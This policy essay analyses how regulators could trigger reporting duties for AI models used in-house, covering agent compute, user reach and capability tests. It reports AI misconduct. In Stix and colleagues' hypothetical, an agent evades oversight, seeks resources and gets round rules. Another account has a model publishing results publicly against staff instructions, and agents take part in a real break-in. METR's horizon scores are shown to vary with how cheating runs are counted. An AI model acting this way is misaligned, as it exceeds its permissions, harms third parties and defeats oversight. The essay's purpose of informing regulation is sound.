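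In *Research acceleration*, published on 6 September 2026, OpenAI says it has reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It says its research organisation uses 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. With eight-hour workdays, that is about 25 hours of agent time for each day a person works, or roughly one agent per person running around the clock. Before June, the agents' total running time was less than the staff's total working time. By mid-August, the median researcher was using more than $600 of inference a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the top tenth more than $7,000.

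These figures measure effort rather than results. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that 3.1 workdays is the amount of work OpenAI hands to agents, not the number of researchers they could replace. By OpenAI's count, people stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning, and staff still set research priorities and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system.

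Both companies have mixed motives, because fast automation impresses investors and recruits but may alarm regulators. Some people at OpenAI are openly worried about it. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a warning the same weekend about the dangers of faster AI progress and called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules.

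### How long models stay in-house

The longer a company uses a model internally before releasing it, the more a reporting duty that starts at release will miss. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report for Apollo Research, found little public evidence of how long this period lasts. The clearest case is GPT-4, which OpenAI had available internally for six months before releasing it. An Anthropic employee told a journalist that the company had a model "as capable as ChatGPT in May 2022", six months before ChatGPT came out. Meta built a code-writing system, TestGen-LLM, for Instagram and Facebook and used it only in-house.

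Companies have given only partial dates for models from 2025 and 2026. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that an unreleased general-purpose model had disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture in geometry. Two months later it was still giving only limited internal access to that model. OpenAI was running training experiments with models of the GPT-6 Astra class by late July and began releasing Astra on 3 September, but its account gives no date for the first use of Astra in everyday work. Anthropic strictly limited distribution of Claude Mythos Preview from early April until its successors arrived in June, according to the newsletter issue *Mythos Begets Fable, Cursor's Composer 2.5, Agents Building Agents*. Some outsiders therefore had access during that period. None of these dates marks when staff began to rely on a model, which a regulator would need to know to measure the timing gap.

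### Agents with wide access

Stix and colleagues concentrate on two dangers. One is that people lose control of an AI system that a company uses to automate its research. This would require the system to be misaligned, meaning it pursues goals its developers didn't intend, and to scheme, meaning it pursues those goals covertly.

They illustrate this with a hypothetical system with the broad task of improving AI research. It starts by cutting the cost of training, so the developers trust it with harder work and more computing power. It then meets obstacles such as slow ethics reviews and people who want to change its objective. Each time it succeeds by quietly getting round a rule or obtaining extra resources, training reinforces that behaviour. Eventually it routinely seeks resources and avoids oversight, and it has access to the systems that train its successors.

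The argument depends on whether training rewards such behaviour and whether monitoring would catch it in time. When Stix and colleagues wrote, researchers had seen some scheming by leading models, but only in controlled tests, and the models were not very good at it. An agent that can change code and start training runs can also do a lot of damage without scheming or hidden goals, by pursuing an ordinary instruction too persistently.

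Stix and colleagues list examples of theft and insider misuse, though these are outside the main scope of their report. An employee with privileged access could use a model for personal purposes, or tamper with the training of the next one so that later models stay loyal to that employee. A foreign government or a competitor could steal a model's parameters, or break in and run hidden jobs on the company's computers. Kwon and Casper add that an employee could accidentally direct an in-house system towards harm by giving it badly written instructions. Weaker safeguards inside the company make all of this worse. For example, someone who stole a helpful-only version would have a model that refuses nothing.

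### Two incidents in July 2026

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) is about the model behind the geometry result. OpenAI designed it to work alone for very long periods. During limited, monitored use by staff, the model did things that OpenAI's pre-deployment tests hadn't predicted, including acting outside the limits of its working environment. In one case it published its results on a public website, although staff had told it to share them only inside the company.

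OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, improved its monitoring and then let a limited group use the model again. When it replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. It concluded that limited internal use finds problems that tests cannot, and so makes a later release safer. That is a good argument for using a model in-house first. It also means that a report of only the earlier test results would have left out these failures. Outsiders read about them only after the model had been back in use for several weeks.

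The model had already affected research outside OpenAI. It had published a better way to train a small language model as an entry in a public competition. OpenAI quickly withdrew the entry, but other competitors had seen it, and several later record-setting entries cited it, including one from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7.

The other incident was the attack on Hugging Face, which disclosed on 16 July that someone had broken into its systems. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company found on 20 July that its own agents had probably done it, between 11 and 13 July. The agents were taking part in a test of hacking ability, and some were running the internal research model that Andrš cites. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported on 26 August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. OpenAI published its own report the same day.

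Outsiders learned of the break-in within days because the victim was another company, which could report it. An attack confined to OpenAI's own systems might have stayed secret. Even so, outsiders waited about six weeks for a full account. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release while it strengthened its controls. In mid-September it said it would regularly publish reports on unexpected or unauthorised behaviour by its models, and disclosed six cases.

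### Progress that outsiders cannot see

The other danger that Stix and colleagues describe is that a company could greatly speed up its own research without anyone outside noticing. They start from an estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given performance threefold each year. Suppose in-house agents raise this to ninefold. After t years the gain is 9^t, so the company has a full year's usual gain when

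9^t = 3, which gives t = 0.5

A year's progress then takes six months. Stix and colleagues call this a tripling of the rate because the yearly gain rises from threefold to ninefold, but measured by time saved, the pace doubles.

If algorithmic progress doubled in pace, a fixed threshold would become outdated much sooner. A capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take about 3.3×10^25 after a year at the usual pace, slightly less than the example model used. At the doubled pace it would take about 1.1×10^25 after one year and 1.2×10^24 after two, which is far below even the European threshold. At first, only the company with the agents would have the new methods, so regulators watching other companies' models would have no reason to lower the threshold.

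Much larger gains are possible in theory. Tom Davidson of Forethought thinks fewer than 100 top human researchers may be behind the biggest innovations, according to Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*. A company whose AI systems matched them could run thousands or millions of copies, and each generation of models might help design the next. Stix and colleagues worry that a company, or a few people within it, could use the resulting lead to gain economic or political power before any government knew about it. If the gains came from software alone, the company would make no large chip purchases that could alert outsiders.

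It is disputed whether software alone could do this, because researchers also need compute to test their ideas. OpenAI says compute limits progress and may become a more important limit as agents remove other obstacles. If so, a company would need more chips to keep accelerating, and outsiders might notice the extra chips.

Faster AI research inside a company would show up late in public economic data. Suppose AI agents double a developer's pace of research in January. A better model might be ready in June and reach customers in September. Surveys of business use might pick it up the following year, and productivity statistics later still. Even accurate data can therefore describe AI as it was a year or more earlier. Kwon and Casper make a related point when they call internal use "upstream" of public release, because decisions inside a company determine which products the public sees and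 when.

Benchmarks respond sooner, because outsiders can run them as soon as a model comes out. But Anthropic argues that public benchmarks cannot show how far AI is speeding up AI development. Companies also deliberately make some released models worse at this work. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, is the same model as the more restricted Claude Mythos 5, but it gives worse answers to prompts about building cutting-edge AI. An outsider who tested Fable 5 would underestimate how useful a version without this limitation could be to Anthropic's researchers.

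Competition somewhat limits how long companies delay releasing a model, since a company that holds back a better model risks losing customers to a rival. Stix and colleagues expect this pressure to weaken if companies come to believe that the first to build human-level AI will win the whole market. Companies would then have a reason to keep their best models away from competitors.

### Evidence against a large speed-up

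Nobody has shown that internal use has already produced a lasting acceleration of this size. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that it had found no sustained doubling of its pace of progress that it could attribute to AI. Its models' test scores had climbed unusually fast earlier in the year. To assess Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic combined many tests into one score, using a method based on Epoch AI's. It credited the faster climb to human research, according to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a page of notes on the method. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* instead describes the jump as about half a year's usual progress in two months and possibly the start of a faster trend. A single jump can't show whether AI sped up progress, because one good idea from a human researcher could raise the score as much as help from thousands of agents.

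Large gains in coding also shrink once the rest of the work is taken into account. Anthropic reported an eightfold rise in the amount of code it produced, but called this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity, as The Decoder reported. People still have to review the code, and their reviews have become the bottleneck. Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, shows how much this matters. If AI makes a share s of the work k times faster and the rest takes as long as before, then

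overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

Making half the work eight times faster speeds up the whole by a factor of about 1.8. Even if AI did that half instantly, the whole would go only twice as fast. Likewise, if Claude did its 26% of Anthropic's research instantly and everything else took as long as before, the company's research would go about 35% faster. The true figure could be higher because AI also helps with much of the other work, but supervising the agents takes time too.

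Ramez Naam, in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (September 2026), reads OpenAI's chart of results on real research tasks as flat, but OpenAI says its agents' success rates on the tasks researchers gave them generally rose between January and July. OpenAI's analysis excluded tasks with uncertain outcomes, and success on well-defined tasks can rise without research as a whole speeding up. OpenAI says overall progress probably won't keep pace with measures like these.

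The available measures are poor. A commenter on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, calls the share of work done by AI a "relatively useless" measure, because a company with AI agents does different work and may run experiments that nobody would have bothered with before. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which assesses a risk report that Anthropic published in February 2026, warns that it is difficult to get well-calibrated answers from staff surveys. It also notes that research could speed up substantially before AI automates all of it. Anthropic's lack of work at AL5 is therefore little reassurance about the pace of its research.

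More recent evidence may point the other way. METR studied Anthropic between August and October 2026, using internal data, test scores for unreleased models and interviews with staff. According to a page of charts by Globaia, METR found about twice the pace of progress, apparently for improvements on well-specified tasks. This summary is secondhand, and agents help most with well-specified tasks, so it doesn't establish that Anthropic's research as a whole has doubled in speed. It does make September's finding look less secure.

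### Companies already above the threshold

Supporters of compute thresholds can reply that the companies with the heaviest internal use are mostly above the thresholds already. OpenAI and Anthropic earn far more than California's $500 million revenue threshold, and their leading models probably took more than 10^26 FLOP to train, so a more complete count of operations would change very little for them. If OpenAI had reported an exact training total for its internal research model, regulators would not have learned from it that agents running the model were taking part in hacking tests. A duty that began at release would not have applied either, because OpenAI kept the model in-house. For these companies, the main failures are in when reports are due and what they must contain.

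In other dangerous industries, oversight begins before a product is on sale. Kwon and Casper point out that nuclear plants have government inspectors on site with live monitoring data, and that drug companies must submit detailed trial plans to the regulator before they begin testing. California's summaries are a step toward this kind of oversight, but they come without inspections.

The reply works less well for companies that publish nothing about their internal use. Stix and colleagues give the example of Safe Superintelligence, which says its only product will be a safe superintelligence, meaning a system far more capable than people. They think all its earlier models will very likely stay in-house. The company could then have too little revenue for California's heavier duties to apply.

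A company above the threshold can also move work between its models. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI put extra security restrictions on Astra because of early evidence that it might have critical hacking capabilities. Over the following week, the compute allocated to Astra-class models in the reinforcement learning work that OpenAI analysed fell by 59.2%. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of that fall. This implies that Astra-class models had previously used about a quarter of the total, and that the total fell by only about 2%. OpenAI moved the work because of its own security rules, not to avoid a reporting duty, but a company could move its agents just as quickly to a model below a reporting threshold.

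## Triggers based on deployment scale and agent compute

A company that moved its agents to a model below the threshold could continue the same work under fewer duties. A trigger based on use would prevent this because it would depend on how much compute the agents use, whichever model they run. Some other proposals stay closer to current law and adjust the training threshold to account for inference. The European Union can already consider how many people use a model.

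### A lower threshold for models built to reason

Ord suggested a rule with two thresholds. It would cover every model with more than 10^26 FLOP of pre-training, and models above about 10^24 whose post-training prepares them for heavy inference. Developers would report a model's pre-training compute and whether they had done such post-training. Regulators would not need usage data, so the reporting duty could begin before release. Ord thinks a 10^26 threshold may already miss at least one model. OpenAI's deep research, a research assistant based on o3, may well outperform a system pre-trained with 10^26 FLOP while technically falling below the threshold.

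The example model, at 3.6×10^25 FLOP, would be exempt at the end of pre-training. It would be covered once its developer trained it with reinforcement learning to reason at length, even though that step may barely change its total training compute.

It is hard to define which models have had this kind of post-training. Developers could stop just short of meeting a strict definition, while a loose one would cover nearly every current language model, because leading developers now routinely train their models to reason. The rule would then become a threshold of 10^24 FLOP, and many small firms would have to report, since a run of that size costs only about $700,000 in chip time at 2024 prices. Developers can also improve a model without extra training, by using repeated attempts or better agent software.

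Ord himself objects that a second threshold would blur the clear boundary that makes thresholds work. Regulators would also learn nothing from it about how a developer uses its model.

### Adding inference compute to the total

Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney (2025), in *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling*, propose a score that combines the two kinds of compute:

C_OOM = a log(C_tr) + b log(C_inf)

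C_tr is training compute, C_inf is inference compute, and a and b are weights. OOM stands for orders of magnitude. Logarithms suit the score because accuracy on many tasks rises by roughly the same amount with each tenfold increase in compute. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues propose the score without giving values for the weights or specifying whether C_inf means the compute for one task or for all of a model's use. The results depend heavily on that choice.

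Suppose a regulator counts one task, sets a at 1, and takes 0.7 for b from Ord's rule of thumb for exchanging inference for training. If the example model normally writes 10,000 tokens per task, it uses 4×10^15 FLOP, and

score = log(3.6×10^25) + 0.7 × log(4×10^15) ≈ 25.56 + 10.92 = 36.48

A model trained with 10^26 FLOP and given the same inference compute would score 36.92. If the regulator set the threshold at that score, the example model would reach it with about 4.3 times its usual inference compute, or 43,000 tokens per task. With 100 times its usual inference compute, it would score 37.88.

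If the regulator counted all use, a chatbot service would look far more dangerous than a hacking attempt. A billion routine answers of 1,000 tokens each would take the example model 4×10^23 FLOP and score about 42.1, whereas a single hacking attempt of 100 million tokens would take 4×10^19 FLOP and score about 39.3. Counting one task at a time reverses the order, because a single routine answer scores only about 35.8. Compute per task is therefore the better guide to capability, while total compute measures the scale of use.

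A limit on compute per task is hard to apply, though, because users often set the budget. The formula also does not account for plateaus or differences between tasks.

Heim later worked on a study of the same question for the European Commission's science service. In it, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) argue that inference by downstream users falls outside a threshold aimed at developers, but they accept that a measure combining training and inference compute could be useful in some contexts. Their argument is much weaker for in-house use, where the developer is also the user.

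### Counting users

The EU AI Act already includes criteria based on use. Annex XIII lists what the Commission must take into account when it decides whether to designate a model as posing systemic risk. One criterion is whether the model has a high impact on the internal market because of its reach, which the Act presumes once the model is available to at least 10,000 registered business users established in the Union. Another is the number of registered end-users, for which the Act gives no figure.

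*General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025) sets out how the Commission could measure this. It defines reach as the number of people who interact directly with a model, for example by typing questions into a chatbot. Reading an AI-written article doesn't count, because otherwise the major models would reach almost every internet user.

Each company that makes a model available, whether or not it built the model, would report monthly how many people had sent the model more than a set number of requests. For websites that don't require an account, the company would count IP addresses instead. The regulator would add up the figures for each model across all the companies that offer it. Röttger and colleagues suggest the reporting duty might start at thousands of users per company, which would cover hundreds of companies. A model's reach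 might count towards systemic risk only once the model had millions of users.

Some counts would be wrong because a single customer who connects to a model through a programming interface may run an app with a million users. Röttger and colleagues would have the app's operator report too, and expect the resulting double counting to be negligible. Their plan also depends on companies reporting honestly, because they think surveys and public signs of popularity, such as download counts, can't show how many people use a particular model. They leave open whether the Act lets the Commission demand monthly reports. The Joint Research Centre (2025), the science service that published the study, expects it and its companion studies to inform policy under the Act, though they don't represent the Commission's position.

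Reach is a reasonable guide to harms that are small for each user but add up across many. Suppose a model has a slight political slant that changes the mind of one user in 10,000. With 100,000 users it would sway about ten people, and with 100 million about 10,000. The model need not be very capable for this to matter. Röttger and colleagues limit their claim to such harms, which include social prejudice and misinformation, and say that reach alone does not plausibly cause catastrophes. A few people with a highly capable model could do far more damage than millions of ordinary users.

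A user count is nearly useless for measuring internal use. An unreleased model has no business customers. Röttger and colleagues would count employees who use a model on a private company system, but if 20 employees direct 5,000 agents, the company would report 20 users. Röttger and colleagues considered counting API requests but rejected the idea because one person may make many. That makes sense for measuring how widely a model has spread, but a request count would reveal a large fleet of agents.

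### How much compute agents use

Agent compute can be estimated from the number of agents and their speed. The example model uses 2 FLOP per active parameter for each token, or 4×10^11 FLOP per token. Suppose 30,000 agents run on it around the clock, the number Anthropic reported for its main internal platform in August 2026, and each writes 50 tokens a second.

- Together they write 30,000 × 50 = 1.5×10^6 tokens a second.
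- This takes 1.5×10^6 × 4×10^11 = 6×10^17 FLOP a second.
- In a day of 86,400 seconds, they use about 5.2×10^22 FLOP.
- In a year, they use about 1.9×10^25 FLOP.

In a year, the agents would use about half as much compute as the example model's pre-training. They would write about 4.7×10^13 tokens, more than the model was pre-trained on, but writing a token takes only a third as many operations as training on one. Like other inference, this compute does not count toward the training total unless the company trains a model on the agents' output. The example model and the speed are assumptions, so the result is not an estimate of Anthropic's own use.

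The largest omission is probably the text that agents read. An agent working on software reads files, error messages and the results of its own commands, and the network has to process each new token. If the agents read ten new tokens for every one they wrote, the yearly total would be 11 times as high, or about 2.1×10^26 FLOP, about twice California's threshold. Providers reduce the computation needed for repeated text by caching (storing earlier results for reuse), so the true multiple depends on how much of the input is new.

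Long contexts add a further cost. As it writes each token, the model refers back to everything already in its context, and Ellis-Mohr and colleagues give the extra compute per token as

2 × layers × attention width × context length

Attention width is the size of the internal representation the model uses for this step. If the example model had 100 layers and an attention width of 10,000, an agent with 100,000 tokens in its context would need another 2×10^11 FLOP per token, increasing the basic figure by 50%.

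The estimate also leaves out the systems that monitor agents' actions and the experiments that agents start, which could use more compute than the agents themselves. But real agents spend some of their time waiting for programs to finish instead of writing, which reduces their compute use. The total could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction for a particular company, so a law would have to specify what to include.

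### Agents, operations or the share spent on AI research

A trigger for agent use could measure the number of agents, the operations they perform, or the share of a company's inference compute that goes to AI research. The table compares four invented companies with hypothetical thresholds of 10,000 agents, 10^25 FLOP of agent compute a year, and 20% of all inference compute going to AI research. All four companies use the example model, and only the second runs its agents faster than 50 tokens a second. The first company also uses 1.9×10^26 FLOP a year to serve customers.

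| Company | Agents | Agent compute per year (FLOP) | Share spent on AI research | Lines crossed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large AI developer with many customers | 30,000 | 1.9×10^25 | 9% | Agents, compute |
| AI developer with no customers and agents ten times as fast | 3,000 | 1.9×10^25 | 100% | Compute, share |
| Bank that uses agents only for customer service | 60,000 | 3.8×10^25 | 0% | Agents, compute |
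| Small AI start-up | 100 | 6.3×10^22 | 100% | Share |

The number of agents is easy to state, but a company could easily manipulate it. The second company does as much computing as the first with a tenth as many agents. An agent can also start others to help with part of a task, and the company would have to decide whether to count them. An agent running a tiny model would count as much as one running the best model in the world.

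The share of compute spent on AI research is the measure most closely tied to concerns about automated AI research, but it also changes when other uses of compute change. If the large developer doubled its service to customers, its share would fall from 9% to about 5%, even if its research agents did as much work as before. The start-up exceeds the threshold because it does only AI research.

Operations are the best of the three measures, because a company can't reduce the total by running fewer or faster agents. But a threshold based on operations alone would also cover the bank. A threshold of 10^25 FLOP a year for agents doing AI research would cover the two large AI developers but not the bank or the start-up. Regulators would need to know how much computing developers use to automate AI development, which Newsom's expert group wants developers to disclose.

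Deciding which work counts as AI research would be difficult. For example, an agent might fix a bug in code that the company uses both to train models and to serve customers. Only the company would know what most agents were doing, and it could classify borderline work to stay below the reporting threshold.

The period over which a threshold counts compute also matters. At the rate above, the agents would take about 193 days to use 10^25 FLOP, so a yearly threshold of that size would bring back part of the timing gap. The company would cross a monthly threshold one-twelfth as large after about 16 days.

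Efficiency gains would weaken a threshold based on operations, just as they weaken one based on training compute. In *Beyond Training*, a study of ways to govern inference, Ansari (2026) warns that high-capability inference will leave a smaller and smaller trace as efficiency improves. If the compute needed for a given job fell threefold in a year, the 30,000 agents could do the same work with about 6×10^24 FLOP and fall below the operations threshold. But companies may respond by giving agents more work. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues note that cheaper inference may increase total use, much as more efficient steam engines increased the use of coal.

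### What outsiders could measure

Companies that sell access to models already record much of what a regulator would need. Ansari studied documentation from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon and rated twenty methods of monitoring, verifying or controlling inference. Fifteen rely on technology that commercial providers already use. All four companies count the tokens in each request, including reasoning tokens and cached text, and record which account sent it. They also keep at least some information on which region handled it. A regulator that also knew the number of active parameters could convert the token counts into operations, including those for the input, which the estimate above leaves out.

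Ansari's ratings show only that the technology exists, and he assesses separately whether it would withstand someone trying to cheat. A second rater scored seven of the methods, agreed with him on five and was one step more cautious on the other two. Ansari finds token counts adequate against three of the six combinations of a cheater's role and resources that could affect them, partly adequate against one and inadequate against two. None of the twenty methods is adequate against a company or government running a model with the resources of a state.

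Reported usage figures are least reliable for in-house agents, where a regulator needs them most. Customers who pay by the token have a reason to check their token counts. When a company runs its own model for its own staff, nobody outside has a bill to compare with the company's report.

A regulator could use hardware records as a second source of evidence. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, April 2026) rates twenty governance methods based on chips and data centres. Cloud companies already record how many hours customers use each type of chip, how the chips are connected and how much power they draw. Each company's records cover only its own cloud and leave out data centres that developers own.

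Software can also use such data to guess what the chips are doing. In one set of tests, it identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model, but researchers haven't systematically tested it against companies that disguise their work. The distinction that matters here, between an agent designing the next model and an agent answering a customer, is harder to detect because both can run the same model on the same chips. Power meters alone can't even distinguish AI training from a climate simulation.

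Counters on the chips could in principle measure operations directly. Nvidia's H100 already has them, but Nvidia designed them for finding faults, and whoever controls the chip's built-in software can access them. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop secure versions, and another four years to get them into wide enough use. Even a secure counter would record only the number of operations, not their purpose.

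In the meantime, a regulator could compare a company's token counts with its chip use, as Erben and colleagues suggest for training compute, but the comparison would be rough. Suppose a company runs its agents on 20,000 Nvidia A100 chips. At 5–20% of peak speed, the range Epoch AI assumes for reinforcement learning, the chips would perform between 9.8×10^24 and 3.9×10^25 FLOP a year. The company could report just under 10^25 FLOP without contradicting the chip records, but the check would expose a false report of 10^24.

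### Many sites, and private data

Unlike a large training run, agents can be split across separate buildings. A company could divide the 30,000 agents equally among six cloud providers, and each would host only 5,000, which would use about 8.6×10^21 FLOP a day. Ord expects this spread to weaken data-centre monitoring, identity checks on cloud customers, and export controls on chips.

Regional records would help only a little. Ansari points out that they show where a provider received and routed a request, but the chips that handled it may be elsewhere. The Commission would also need help from other governments to check most cloud records because, according to Erben and colleagues, about 75% of data centres are outside Europe.

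Spreading agents over many sites mainly defeats a trigger that relies on cloud providers. A company knows how many agents it runs in total, so a law could require it to add up its own use and require each cloud provider to confirm the part it hosts. Ansari describes a similar proposal by Egan and Heim, in which cloud providers track each customer's chip-hours and issue warnings as the customer approaches a threshold, without looking at the customer's data or code. A company that ran some agents on its own chips could still leave them out of its total.

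Monitoring inference also raises privacy questions that monitoring training does not. A record of a training run concerns one company's project, while records of individual requests can contain medical questions, legal problems or trade secrets. A trigger based on operations avoids most of this, because a regulator needs only totals. A trigger based on the share of compute used for AI research is more intrusive, since someone would have to look at what the agents were doing to check the classification. For in-house agents, the main concern would be trade secrets, as the records could reveal which research ideas a company was pursuing.

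The text may also be gone by the time a regulator asks for it. OpenAI normally keeps the logs it uses to detect abuse for 30 days and deletes them sooner for some customers, and Google's standard period is 90 days. A yearly inspection would find token totals in billing records but little evidence of what most of those tokens were for, so the law would have to require companies to keep a sample of the text.

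### Why no government uses an agent-compute trigger

As of autumn 2026, no government appears to have adopted a trigger based on agent compute. Ansari lists the EU AI Act, the revoked American order and Britain's voluntary arrangements, and finds no duty attached to inference in any of them. California's summaries cover internal use, but the law sets no quantity of inference at which a duty begins. The European criteria on business users and end-users come closest to a trigger based on scale of use, but they measure reach rather than compute.

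Executive Order 14110's reporting rule for computing clusters could have covered some agents indirectly. It applied to clusters with a theoretical peak above 10^20 operations a second and fast internal connections. The 30,000 agents above need 6×10^17 operations a second. If their chips ran at 10% of peak speed, they would need a cluster with a peak of 6×10^18 operations a second, which is 6% of the order's threshold. The company would have had to report only if it ran the agents on a much larger cluster, and its report would have described the cluster but not the agents.

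Such triggers are absent partly because lawmakers wrote the European and Californian rules in 2024 and 2025, before companies reported using agents on this scale.

Regulators also lack the data to choose a sensible threshold. Few companies publish their agent compute, so nobody outside them knows whether a threshold of 10^25 FLOP a year would cover two companies or two hundred. Röttger and colleagues faced the same problem with thresholds based on reach, and suggested that companies start reporting several months before the regulator sets the threshold. That would also work for agent compute, and the regulator could begin with the developers it already covers.

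A more lasting objection is that deployment compute can be hard to predict, and California's yearly review must consider predictability. A developer plans its training compute in advance, but it may not know how many agents its staff will use next month or how much those agents will read. A monthly threshold with a short period to report after crossing it would ease this problem, because the company would need to know only what it had already used.

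Difficulty with verification is not a strong reason to prefer training thresholds to triggers based on token totals, because training thresholds have also relied on companies' own figures. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found that the European Union, the United States and Britain had not set up any independent technical way to check those figures. A government that accepts a company's own estimate of its training compute could also accept its token totals, though it would have more trouble with the company's account of what the tokens were for.

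## Triggers based on capability evaluations

A token count shows how much work a company's agents do, but it is a poor measure of what they can do. A law could instead impose a duty when a model reaches a set level on a capability evaluation (a test of what a model can do) run under stated conditions.

### From test to duty

A regulator would first choose a dangerous ability, such as breaking into a company's network without human help. It would then choose a test, such as the simulated 32-step attack that AISI uses, and a passing level, such as completing the whole attack in at least two of ten attempts. The regulator would also specify the version of the model to test (with or without its safeguards), its tools, the tokens it may use on each attempt and the software that runs it. If the model passed, the developer might have two weeks to notify the government and submit a risk assessment.

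Capability evaluations address the counting gap directly because they measure what a model can do, whether the ability came from pre-training, reinforcement learning, a teacher model or long reasoning. Caparelli Piochi's *The Inference Gap*, a proposal presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, gives the example of the Chinese reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. It took about 3.5×10^24 FLOP to train, roughly a third of the European threshold, yet matched the results OpenAI had reported for o1. A test strict enough to catch o1 would probably have caught R1 too.

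The timing gap closes only if the developer tests the model before using it internally. Suppose the developer of the example model starts internal use in January, tests the model in June and releases it in July. If the model passes the test, the duty starts in June, after five months of internal use.

Developers would also have to repeat the tests as a model changes. Heim and Koessler suggest that companies can choose which versions to test by tracking effective compute, which adjusts training compute to account for better algorithms. They advise regulators not to use this measure themselves, because researchers haven't agreed on how to calculate it and outsiders lack the data.

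A capability trigger does not by itself address the content gap. A test result shows what a model can do, so the law would still have to specify what the developer must report about how the model is used.

### Europe's power to designate models

The AI Act already contains a capability-based trigger. According to the *Article 51* page of the European Commission's online guide to the Act, a general-purpose model counts as posing systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities, judged by suitable technical methods including benchmarks, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The 10^25 FLOP threshold only creates a presumption that a model meets the first condition.

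The European Commission's *Article 52* bases the duty to notify the Commission on the capability condition itself. On a plain reading, a provider must report a model whose capabilities match those of the most advanced models, even if it trained the model with less than 10^25 FLOP. If the provider does not, the Commission can designate the model on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel of independent experts. The provider can request a reassessment after six months, but only with new reasons. The European Commission's *Recital 111* explains that designation is meant to complement the compute threshold.

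Ord points out that European regulators could rely on tests run with large inference budgets, but that California's regulators could not under SB 53. The Californian law requires large developers to explain how they set capability thresholds, but only for models trained with more than 10^26 operations.

The European power covers only general-purpose models, which the Act defines by their "significant generality" and their competence at a wide range of tasks. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that ESM3, a protein model, meets many of the Act's criteria for systemic risk. But the Act's wording is ambiguous for biological models, and the Commission's guidance uses the ability to generate language, images or video as a criterion. A model capable of helping someone design a pathogen could therefore fall outside the power because it lacks that ability.

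Heim and Koessler read "high-impact capabilities" as a standard that moves with the leading models. A model as dangerous as last year's leader could therefore fall outside it because this year's leader is more capable. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) argues that high-impact capabilities are necessary but not sufficient, because the model must also pose a systemic risk as the Act defines that term elsewhere. On that reading, a high test score would not be enough to show that the duties apply.

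A study for the Commission's science service, described in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, proposes measuring these capabilities by applying principal components analysis to scores on a diverse set of existing benchmarks. This statistical method finds the few combinations of scores that account for most of the differences between models. It suits a definition based on general ability, but would work less well for a model trained for one dangerous skill, since a large gain on hacking tests alone might barely change a measure built from many subjects.

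### Thresholds that developers set for themselves

Most leading developers have written capability thresholds into their safety policies. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared the policies of twelve companies and found such thresholds in nine and conditions for halting development in eight. The most common thresholds concern biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research. Signatories to the European code of practice commit to setting measurable risk tiers based on capabilities, including at least one that the model has not yet reached.

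Few of these thresholds are test scores. A model reaches OpenAI's High level for biology, for example, when it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. Staff have to judge which test results show this. xAI and the start-up Magic rely more on numerical benchmarks.

OpenAI requires strong safeguards before it releases a model at its High capability level, and suitable security during development. A model at the Critical level, which could create an unprecedented route to severe harm, needs safeguards during development whether or not the company plans to release it.

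GPT-6 Astra was OpenAI's first model at the Critical level for hacking. When OpenAI restricted internal work on the model on 7 August 2026, the company had said only that it could not rule out that level (Reuters, *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*). OpenAI classified the model as Critical on 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, and began releasing it to selected customers two days later.

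The internal restrictions therefore came 25 days before the designation and 27 days before release. OpenAI acted on early evidence, and a law that required a confirmed result would have applied later. But OpenAI itself wrote the threshold and decided whether the model had reached it. Companies can also rewrite their policies. Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause development without adequate safeguards in February 2026, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. California requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, but lets them choose the thresholds.

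### How much a score depends on conditions

On 3 September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation scored GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of interactive puzzles that people can solve completely. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, the software that runs the model in the test. The score was 99.9% with another harness, which used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context. If a law set a threshold of 80% without naming a harness, whether the model crossed it would depend on which harness was used.

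The standard harness is better for comparing developers, because it runs all their models with the same software. The higher score may be more useful for a trigger, since a customer or an attacker can choose whatever software works best.

Scoring rules can matter even more. METR's time horizon is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In June 2026, METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol gave a horizon of 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored cheating. The horizon is lower if cheating runs count as failures than if they count as successes. METR did not consider the results robust. A duty that began at 40 hours would have applied under two of these scoring rules but not the third.

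Neither way of scoring is obviously right for a regulator. A model that cheats hasn't shown that it can do the task, but its ability to evade the rules may be what a safety law should detect.

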